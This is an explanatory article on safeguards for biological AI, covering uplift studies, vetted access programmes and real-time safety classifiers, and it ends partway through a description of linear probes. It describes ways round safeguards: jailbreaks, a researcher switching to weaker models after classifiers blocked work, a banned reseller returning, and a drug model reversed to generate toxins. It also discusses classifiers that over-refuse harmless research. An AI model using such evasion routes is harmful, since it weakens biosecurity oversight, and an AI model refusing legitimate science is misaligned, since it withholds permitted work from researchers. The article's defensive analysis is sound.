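# Access control, monitoring and red-teaming as adaptive safeguards for biological AI

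## Biological AI systems and the misuse that safeguards are meant to prevent

Biological AI systems are AI systems that give substantial help with biological work, such as explaining a failed experiment, proposing a new protein or running a laboratory robot. They can speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, but some of the same help would also be useful to someone who wanted to make or spread a dangerous pathogen. The companies that build and host these systems therefore limit who may use them, watch for signs of misuse, and bring in specialists to try to get around these safeguards. Which measures make sense depends largely on the kind of system.

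### Three kinds of system

The most familiar kind is the general language model, such as Claude, Gemini or the GPT models behind ChatGPT. It learns mostly from text and answers in text. A doctoral student can ask one to explain a paper from a neighbouring field, or to suggest why a routine cell culture died.

Biological design models instead learn from biological data, often protein or DNA sequences, to predict properties or propose designs. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence, which helps chemists look for drugs that bind to it. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion DNA bases, the letters of the genetic code, and can predict the effect of a mutation or write long stretches of new DNA. The research group Epoch AI has counted 1,196 AI models in biology, and the two largest categories are protein engineering and the design of small molecules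 such as drugs.

An agent is a language model that can use software or equipment to carry out a series of steps as well as describe them. CRISPR-GPT, for example, plans gene-editing experiments. Junior researchers have used it to edit genes successfully, according to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. In the more recent *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory's robot and instruments while people operated the bench and judged the results. These kinds of system overlap in practice, since an agent can use a design model as a tool.

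Different kinds of biological AI systems need different defences. People make requests to a language model in words, which often hint at their purpose, so a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes one such policy. The company trains its models to refuse plainly harmful requests and to answer dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate research or harm, with a general explanation but no step-by-step instructions.

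Refusal of this sort has no obvious counterpart in a model that reads and writes sequences. The input is a string of letters or a list of desired properties, the output is another string, and neither shows the user's purpose. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers reversed the objective of a generative drug-discovery model, from avoiding toxicity to seeking it, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules without making any request the model could have refused. Developers of design models rely more on leaving hazardous data out of the training set, restricting access, and checking the sequences the models generate. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, though other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing capability with further training.

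Planning software and tools can make an AI agent more capable than its language model alone. Chan and colleagues note that they can also lead the agent to provide help that the model alone would refuse to give. Safeguards therefore have to cover an agent's actions as well as its answers.

### Dual use

Refusal training is limited because dangerous requests do not always look dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of the company's Claude models, gives botulinum toxin as an example. Several nations pursued it as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses to treat migraine and muscle spasticity. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals could likewise give early warning of a pandemic strain or help someone create one.

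Even researchers who sincerely describe the purpose of their work may be wrong about it. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, assumed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the overall goal.

A filter based on subject matter will therefore block some harmless work (false positives). If its developers loosen it to spare researchers, it will let some harmful work through (false negatives). The number of false positives worth accepting depends on how much the system would help someone trying to cause harm.

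### Measuring uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does a task with the AI than with the other means available, usually the internet. Much of the early concern rested on a model's own test score, which does not measure uplift. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their specialties.

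Models have improved since, but later results are not always comparable with these. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no images. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research institute RAND, 2026) found that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative. The recent gains are mainly on the difficult tasks, which in theory are also the most relevant to real risk.

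To measure uplift itself, researchers have to compare people with and without the AI. An early OpenAI study of 100 participants, which Chan and colleagues summarise, found at most a mild and statistically non-significant benefit from GPT-4. Later models did much more for their users, at least on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet. Others could also use a range of models, among them o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. (Ten of the participants alternated between the two conditions from task to task; the other 47 stayed in one.)

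Novices with AI assistance had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The headline result presents this odds ratio as a 4.16-fold difference in accuracy, but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on pathogens of concern as weapons, AI assistance raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for the experts. Models working alone often scored higher than assisted novices, which suggests that the participants were not getting all the help the models could give.

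Zhang and colleagues also stress that 89.6% of the assisted participants gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is rather weak evidence about real misuse, because the figure comes from what participants happened to write about the experience, and they were answering benchmark questions rather than planning an attack.

The effect was much smaller in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices, run in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The models were the current ones from Anthropic,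 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and later GPT-5. Their safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag restricted requests or answers, were off, so they cannot explain the result. Four of the 77 assisted participants (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%).

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, even though those numbers alone suggest no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share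 of the assisted group reached the step. Together, these results best fit a modest benefit, not a very large one, for those models and users.

Experts and practised forecasters had expected more: 27% success with the models and 12% without. In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

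Whether the small effect will last depends on its cause. A common explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models was part of the cause. In one task, 60 assisted participants requested materials, and by the original count 56 of them requested the right ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a much higher rate than the original count implied. The models had often been wrong about a planning step that takes no manual skill, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

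Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind part of that reanalysis, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that a lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational skills. They base this on long professional experience, not a trial. The UK government's AI Security Institute has some experimental support for the same concern. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also reported that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

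Uplift is large for work on a computer but, in the best trial so far, modest for laboratory work. That trial tested models from mid-2025, and the gap between computer and laboratory work may well have narrowed since. Anthropic's 2025 models fell well below the point of meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user in dangerous research, but the company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

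### Who might misuse them

Average uplift among student volunteers is weak evidence of the uplift a trained virologist or a weapons programme would get. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought the chief danger was a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. These two groups are very different, so a safeguard that stops one may barely slow the other.

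Chan and colleagues argue that lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting from AI, and still lack skill, materials and equipment. Safeguards can affect these actors most. A refusal or a safety classifier may deny them the instructions. If they get the instructions elsewhere, they may still need to buy DNA, which can subject them to synthesis screening, the checks that DNA makers run on orders and customers.

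An organised group can pool its skills and turn the same information into practical capacity. It can also divide the work among several people, so that no single request looks alarming. To detect this, a provider needs account-level monitoring, which looks for signs of misuse across a user's requests over time, and a way to link accounts used by the same group.

Insiders are harder to stop than outsiders. A scientist employed at a laboratory will pass an identity check without deception and may have good reason to request restricted material. Chan and colleagues therefore expect safeguards in the model to be less effective against insiders. Stricter vetting adds little once a person qualifies, but later review of usage records and supervision by the employer can do more.

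States already have specialists, laboratories and private data, so the relative uplift from AI is smaller, though even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of potentially dangerous research on its platform, several of them linked to state-supported programmes. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In one case, its classifiers blocked high-risk work on the stronger models, and the researcher turned to the weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help with data, planning and writing. In another, the operator of a service that resold access was back within days of a ban. These are the company's judgements of its own defences, though the second case reflects poorly on them. The cases suggest that a provider can make its help less useful and harder to get without stopping a determined programme. *No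 Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026) summarises an analysis that draws a similar distinction between lone attackers, who may be blocked by cutting off information and materials, and states, which governments mostly have to deter.

### Access control, monitoring and red-teaming

Access control consists of the rules and checks that determine who may use a system and which of its capabilities each user gets. Monitoring means examining requests, answers and patterns of use for signs of misuse, during an exchange or afterwards. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to defeat a safeguard to find its faults.

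Access control, monitoring and red-teaming each make up for something the others lack. Access control will admit some people it should have kept out, and monitoring gives the provider a second chance to notice them. Monitoring depends on filters and reviewers recognising misuse, and the provider cannot learn from its alerts about misuse that did not trigger one. Red-teamers look for those gaps. Their findings, and the results of investigations into real accounts, go back to the people who maintain the filters and set the access rules. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the investigative part of this cycle in five stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt and strengthen.

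Such safeguards are adaptive when their owners revise the rules, filters and permissions as models, users and attacks change. All three have changed quickly. Models have stopped making some of the errors that held novices back in 2025, users learn to ask better questions, and banned operators return under new identities. Hong and colleagues conclude from their trial that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

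Revising safeguards can mean loosening them for some users. Two of the five cases in Anthropic's report concerned toxins and venoms. The biological classifier did little to block this work because its designers had aimed it at known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The research could have led to painkillers or to poisons, and a broader filter would have blocked both. The company therefore concluded that it should offer its strongest biological abilities through a trusted access programme, in which vetted users get a more capable or less restricted model.

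## Deciding who may use which model

A trusted access programme requires someone to decide whom to trust with which model. The checks need to be strict enough to stop people who have only a plausible story, but not so strict that they keep out scientists with good reasons to apply. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes "managed access", which means giving a model only to users who meet stated criteria, with stricter criteria for riskier models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation concerned with nuclear and biological threats, published the framework in January 2026.

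Carter and Butchello wrote mainly for the developers of biological design models, many of whom work in universities and have no staff to spare for security. They first held six interviews with people who had set up or considered managed access to biological tools or data. They then interviewed 15 people about a first version and discussed a full draft at a workshop in September 2025. Interviews can show which checks developers find workable, but not how many would-be attackers those checks would stop.

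### Full model or hosted access

A developer can release the code, the training data and the weights of a design model separately. The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms, and other scientists can often judge a new method from the code alone. A competent team that also has the training data can train an equivalent model if it can afford the computing. The weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them along with the code has the finished model.

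A user with the full model can run it, train it further and pass it on without anyone watching, and can also remove any protections the developer built in. A developer who has posted the full model publicly cannot take it back.

With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers. Users send it requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another. The provider can count the requests, look for unusual patterns, screen what users enter and close accounts. Carter and Butchello therefore allow lighter checks for hosted access than for the full model.

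| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may have hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers protein or DNA sequences from across nature, without laboratory validation | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Identified users who also show a reason for access | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
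| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | Identified users who also document a specific project | Identified users who also show a reason for access |

Above level 1, hosting lowers the requirement by one level. Carter and Butchello do not calculate the size of this reduction, and probably could not, because the right size depends on how well the host monitors requests. They make the reduction conditional on "appropriate" oversight, but describe many oversight methods as underdeveloped. Keeping the weights on the host's own server without ever checking the requests does not justify the reduction.

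### Setting the risk level

A model's level depends first on how much its abilities would help someone cause harm. To help developers judge this, Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight categories of tool, from the design of viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) to laboratory automation. They adapted the list from a 2025 risk index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

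Some features can then move a model up a level. One is the use of new experimental data, because data on pathogens are scarce and a model with its own supply may have abilities that others lack. Another is the ability to produce working designs very different from anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed this ability. A third is the ability to work across many kinds of organism.

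Developers cannot rate a model just by adding up these features. The example at level 2 is about as general as a design model can be, yet it ranks below a model for a single gene-therapy virus. It seems to rank lower mainly because nobody has validated it in the laboratory, so its rating is provisional. A later experiment could show that it belongs at level 3. By then several laboratories might hold the weights, and the licence that Carter and Butchello suggest for level 2 would have let them share the weights with other identified users. A developer who expects such experiments would do better to host the model from the start.

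A full risk assessment would also cover who might misuse the model and whether they would succeed. Few developers know enough about how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck to judge this. Many developers will rate their own models with the help of the scenarios and examples, and they have reasons to rate them low. A level 1 model needs no checks, and so no staff to run them. A low rating also avoids trouble with most scientific journals and many funders, which require authors to share their data and tools openly. Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed had negotiated with journals over what to release.

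However, a journal may accept a study whose materials are not fully open. A study in *Science* tested whether synthesis screening could recognise sequences that AI tools had disguised. Its team judged that some of the materials could help people get past the screening, so Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science arranged tiered access to data and tools from the study.

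### Checking the user

The basic check begins with an automated test of the applicant's email address or phone number. A reviewer then looks for an affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in biological AI. An institutional email address is the simplest evidence. Applicants without one can point to membership of a relevant group or explain their connection, and the reviewer can look up an unfamiliar group.

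A user who has to show a reason for access goes through further checks. The reviewer confirms the person's identity with a phone or video call, or from a government document, and looks for a link to the scientific community. Evidence of this link can include publications, conference talks or an ORCID record, which gives a researcher a permanent identification number. For someone in industry, public information about the company may show that its work is relevant. Users should also complete training on preventing misuse, if a suitable course exists.

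People who want the full version of a level 4 model face the strictest check, which examines the project itself. The reviewer can ask for grant papers, confirm that the institution supports or oversees the work, and contact a second person there who knows the plans.

Much of this comes from makers of synthetic DNA, who must decide whether to fill a customer's order. For an order of harmless DNA, good practice is close to the basic check above. For DNA that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, makers often want signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer, which is more than Carter and Butchello recommend even at level 4. The difference is reasonable if a design model supplies only information, because a DNA maker ships physical material. It becomes harder to defend once someone connects the model to laboratory equipment, as *LabApprentice* did with a language model. Carter and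 Butchello accept that such systems may need additional oversight but do not specify what kind.

A few interviewees thought that the basic check, together with hosted access, would also make it less likely that language models or other automated programs could use a design model on their own. As agents get better at finding and using scientific tools, a host will increasingly need to know which person is responsible for a request.

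### A gene-therapy model under both kinds of access

Carter and Butchello's example of a level 3 model is one that designs variants of adeno-associated virus (AAV), which doctors use in gene therapy to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Many people have caught natural AAV and are immune to it, so the treatment may not work for them. Variants that escape this immunity could let more patients benefit. The same property would be dangerous in a harmful virus, which is a good reason to rate the model above level 2. But the model is unlikely to work for viruses other than AAV, so it does not belong at level 4.

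Suppose a doctoral student wants the full model to train it further on measurements from their own laboratory. The developer checks the student's university email address, holds a short video call, and finds the student's name on a conference programme. The student must explain why the work needs this model, but need not produce a grant letter. Before sending the weights, the developer has the student sign a licence that forbids passing them on. A signature is a firmer commitment than a click on "I agree", though neither physically prevents copying. A developer who wants more assurance can instead let the student work with the weights inside a protected computing system that blocks downloads.

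If the developer hosts the model instead, the student needs only the basic check of contact details and affiliation, and no longer has to find a computer that can run the model. But the host can see how the student uses it. A few dozen designs a week would probably attract no attention, but thousands overnight might lead the host to ask for the proof of identity it didn't require at first. The student may still be able to train the model further, since some APIs let users do this with their own data without giving them the weights.

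For this student, hosted access is probably the better choice. A scientist who wants to examine how the model works, or to reproduce a published result exactly, has a stronger case for the full version. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons whenever possible.

### Who is left out, and who pays

A person with the same scientific purpose but no university affiliation would find both routes harder. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the usual measures of legitimacy, such as publications, institutional email addresses and well-known employers, favour people in rich, established institutions over those in newer or poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. This is unfair to individuals, and it could also keep these tools from a small public health laboratory in a poor country, which may be the first to face an outbreak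 and need them urgently.

Some interviewees replied that the criteria should be flexible, and one wanted a person, not an automated system, to make the decision. Another participant stressed that every legitimate user should have free or cheap access. Carter and Butchello add that hosting can make access fairer. Many scientists lack the computers or programming skill to run a large design model, even if they were free to download it. A hosted version with a simple interface would be more useful to them than open weights.

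That addresses unequal computing power well, but it doesn't help a scientist who has a laptop and a sound project but works at an institution the reviewer has never heard of. The flexible human reviewer matters more for that scientist, but human review is slow and expensive.

Some scientists may also be reluctant to apply. Interviewees said that people in other countries might find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers fear a record of their interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. More flexible criteria would not remove that fear, so the provider would have to convince users that it collects little data and protects it.

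Vetting also burdens developers. Many interviewees thought simple registration would be little trouble for users, but Carter and Butchello warn that institutions with few resources or frequent staff changes could struggle to maintain even that. Checks at levels 3 and 4 need continuing support. One small international organisation in their case studies had built a tool for testing synthesis screening and was considering tiered access to it. It expected each application to take staff time, and possibly to incur legal fees for data agreements and export controls. A small foundation that shares biological datasets had so far avoided formal vetting, mainly because it dealt with people it already knew. But staff at US national laboratories were confident they had the computers, lawyers and procedures to manage access themselves.

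Carter and Butchello propose sharing the burden through a common platform, which could host many models and apply the same checks to all its users. Funders could pay for the computing. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own AI tools. A funder is well placed to run such a platform because it already knows its grant holders and their projects. People it has never funded could be at a disadvantage, however, so the platform would still need a way for them to get access. Running it would also be expensive, since it requires computing, software maintenance and user support.

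Larger companies can bear these costs, and some already offer tiered access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, but it gives the weights only to people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. Biosecurity is only one of the motives for such arrangements. For example, a student could get the AlphaFold 3 weights, but a drug company with an excellent safety record could not.

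### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic do not share the weights of their strongest models, so they choose between forms of hosted access. Their programmes differ in which model a verified user gets and how freely it answers dual-use requests.

One OpenAI scheme covers its mainline (general-purpose) models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains the application form and the contract. Organisations apply, so a scientist working alone has no obvious way to get access. The person who fills in the form must have a verifiable identity and affiliation and the authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI can request more documents before approval and during access.

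The programme accepts a wide range of work, including drug and vaccine development, public health, genomics, biosafety, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which would cover an investor's examination of a biotechnology company. However, customers may use the programme only for the activities described in their approved application, and they must report any material change. For example, a company approved for diagnostic work could not simply switch to engineering viruses.

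False information on the form is a serious breach of contract. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or make further access depend on new conditions. If use of the customer's credentials violates the terms, the customer must also cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, unless it is a government customer that the law prevents from agreeing to this. A large drug company can have its lawyers assess that risk, but a small institute may hesitate to sign even if its scientists would pass every check.

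OpenAI relaxes the safeguards themselves for a smaller group of institutions through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Models in the programme can give more detailed answers in dual-use areas, where OpenAI usually withholds step-by-step instructions. They still block answers associated with weapons or other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. Applicants must already have a service agreement with the company and request the form from their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls along with the intended use. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause considerable friction for some researchers doing beneficial work, and the programme is meant to reduce it for a few of them.

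OpenAI's most capable biological models belong to a separate family called GPT-Rosalind. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes the first of them as a model for drug discovery and related research. OpenAI offered it in April as a preview for qualified business customers in the United States, and since 11 September 2026 eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply for access. They must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting.

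Deciding who may use GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is especially important because OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and describes trusted access as the primary safeguard. An impostor who gets an account has already passed the main obstacle and doesn't have to get past the refusals a general model would give. OpenAI still monitors use.

OpenAI's customer guide, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, describes two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing papers, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. It uses the existing 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research. Research is for work at the frontier of biology and includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. An organisation in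 Discovery needs a further review before it can move to Research.

To apply for access, a verified member of an organisation with authority to represent it submits the research plans and intended uses. If OpenAI approves them, a verified owner or administrator of the organisation's account must accept the terms and authorise activation. In the business version of ChatGPT, an administrator must then give individual users access to the model. Joining an approved workspace is not enough to get access, and approval for one university laboratory does not cover everyone with an email address at that university.

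This last stage makes the customer responsible for part of the security. OpenAI tells customers who use custom roles to leave the model off by default and turn it on only for approved users. It also warns that a user with several roles may get a permission from one role even when another has it switched off. A careless administrator could therefore give an unvetted colleague access to the model without the colleague deceiving anyone.

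Approved organisations may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work. They must not share their credentials or build the model into a product for outside customers. Without these rules, one approved company could give any number of unvetted users access to the model.

The scheme is open to organisations other than large companies, but not on equal terms. The customers OpenAI named at launch included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the non-profit Allen Institute. University laboratories in the United States can apply through an Academic Plan, which includes free seats but not API access. University laboratories elsewhere have to go through an organisation with a suitable business agreement. For biodefence projects, OpenAI has invited applications from academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams, and it has extended access to selected US and allied government bodies.

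Scientists who do not qualify for the restricted model can still use OpenAI's life sciences plugin, which is open to anyone and connects the company's mainline models to more than 50 databases and tools. OpenAI's Rosalind Workbench does not require access to the restricted model either. This weakens the fairness objection for people who need help with routine analysis, but it is less useful to a virologist in a poor country who needs detailed answers to dual-use questions.

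Rejected applicants get little guidance. OpenAI's customer guide refers them to the instructions in their decision notice and says that reapplying does not guarantee approval. Carter and Butchello recommend transparent and defensible criteria that reviewers apply consistently. OpenAI's published principles specify what kind of evidence an organisation should gather, but not how much would be enough.

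### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic gives verified scientists a less restricted version of a model that the public can already use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying system. Fable is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is available only to vetted organisations. Life scientists apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, announced on 17 September 2026, which offers separate Standard Use and High-risk Use grants. One condition of access is that Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default, under a policy described in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

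Scientists without verified access appear to lose very little in general scientific computing. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

It could matter much more to someone working on toxins or viruses. In a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, but Anthropic's comparison includes no score for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on. Narrower safeguards also reduce the number of scientists who have to prove who they are to do ordinary work. Anthropic launched an earlier model, Fable 5, with a very broad biology classifier and later rewrote its rules to allow more harmless uses.

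The US government has helped decide who gets these models. Anthropic developed the biology access programme for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, in partnership with it. An earlier model, Mythos 5, was unavailable for a time while under export controls, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved. A verified laboratory can therefore lose access through no fault of its own. Scientists outside the United States have reason to be cautious about building a long project around such a model, even if Anthropic approves their application.

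Anthropic has done more to lower the price of its ordinary products. In *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), it offered 10,000 seats to scientists around the world for one year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats with higher usage limits cost $15 a month. This should help researchers with little money, but a subsidised subscription doesn't give them permission to use Mythos, and an unfamiliar institute still has to satisfy the reviewers.

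### The vetted insider

Checks on identity and affiliation do little against an insider, who can pass them without lying. Carter and Butchello's strictest check is somewhat better because a colleague has to know about the project, though the colleague may know only the innocent part of it.

The same difficulty applies to whole institutions. Most researchers at Biopreparat could have filled in an application form sincerely, and a reviewer who asked their institution to vouch for them would have been relying on the organisation that ran the weapons programme.

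OpenAI's main approach is to make employers share responsibility. Its biology research contract requires customers to have misconduct policies, channels for reporting misconduct, and basic controls on insiders. The controls include regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a division of duties among people with special privileges. Customers must also name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme, and must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

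A large drug company probably has a security department that can do all this. In a laboratory of eight people, the named person may well be the head of the laboratory, who cannot independently check their own conduct. The 24-hour rule also helps only after someone has noticed a problem. These duties are most useful against a junior employee acting alone in a well-run organisation, and much less useful against a senior scientist whom nobody supervises closely.

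Vetting can still help after it has let the wrong person in, because the provider knows who is responsible for the account and what work they said they would do. If a group approved to study plant enzymes starts asking about human viruses, a reviewer has a specific discrepancy to investigate and someone to call. The same requests from an anonymous account would be much harder to interpret. Carter and Butchello therefore value managed access partly as a foundation for oversight. OpenAI gives up some of this advantage by monitoring Research customers, who have access to its most capable biological models, less strictly than Discovery customers.

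## Screening requests and answers as they happen

Most users of a general language model have not been vetted, and a vetted user can still ask for something outside the approved work. Companies that host models therefore also check individual requests and answers as they happen. These checks must finish within moments, often with no information about the user beyond the conversation.

### One request through a hosted system

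A researcher might ask a hosted model why a weakened virus for a vaccine is growing poorly in cell culture. The question is routine, because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic uses live vaccines as an example of how hard it can be to tell beneficial requests from harmful ones.

An input classifier may examine the question before the model answers it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in biology, the company's label for models that could meaningfully help novices create biological threats. Models with this label get extra safeguards. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, a fast classifier checks every conversation for biology or cybersecurity content, and a second model trained to reason about safety handles anything it flags. The vaccine question is obviously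 about biology, so it would go to the second model.

If neither blocks the question, the model's training still affects the answer. Under OpenAI's policy on dual-use requests, the researcher would probably get an explanation of the likely causes but no detailed fix.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection AI taught its Beam model when to refuse. A model given the company's safety policy wrote several answers to each request, and another model removed those that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Reflection then trained a version of Beam on the remaining answers without showing it the policy, so that it would learn to apply the principles unprompted. Next, Reflection rewarded this version for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones. It refused 8.3% more of the harmful requests than before, in relative terms, but answered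 10.5% fewer of the harmless ones. Reflection later merged it with a version trained for general ability, which reversed about half of the gain in refusing harmful requests and most of the loss in answering harmless ones.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its surface behaviour but leaves the underlying abilities in place, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks, can sometimes bring those abilities out. A separate classifier gives the provider another chance to catch the resulting answer.

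*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic "exchange classifier" that checks the request, then checks the answer in the context of that request, a few words at a time as the model writes. An earlier Anthropic system checked answers with a separate classifier that had no access to the request, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning was clear only from the question. Two of the GPT-5.6 models have a similar check that monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another check determines whether it can continue.

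The provider can then let the answer through or refuse. OpenAI's monitors block an unsafe response and send the case to automated review, and to a person if necessary. Anthropic has also used a fallback model. In August 2026, a virology question put to Claude Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 5, a capable model with weaker biological abilities. Our vaccine researcher would still have received an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

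### Rules, examples and a threshold

Developers of this kind of classifier start by writing rules for which content it should flag and which it should allow. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution. The developers use the rules to generate example conversations of both kinds, then train a small language model to tell them apart. For vaccines, the rules might allow an explanation of how a weakened virus produces immunity but restrict detailed help with growing one. The examples include different ways people might phrase either request.

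The trained classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but interrupts more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for several of their classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This sets in advance how often the classifier interrupts ordinary users, and the developers must then measure how much misuse it catches at that threshold.

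Loosening the threshold is a crude way to fix a classifier that blocks too much, because it lets through harmful requests along with harmless ones that have similar scores. Better rules and examples can help the classifier score them differently. When Anthropic revised the rules and examples for Fable 5, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic kept a "safety margin" of blocked requests that are very probably harmless, but made it narrower.

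### A cheap filter before a careful one

Running a classifier on every word of every conversation is expensive. Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Checking each answer together with its question costs even more, because the classifier for answers has to be larger.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by checking exchanges in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. Since the first stage does not refuse anyone, it can raise many false alarms without users noticing. But it must not miss much, because a harmful exchange that it does not flag never reaches the second stage. They therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's red-teaming.

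Their final version uses an even cheaper first stage called a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, which represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

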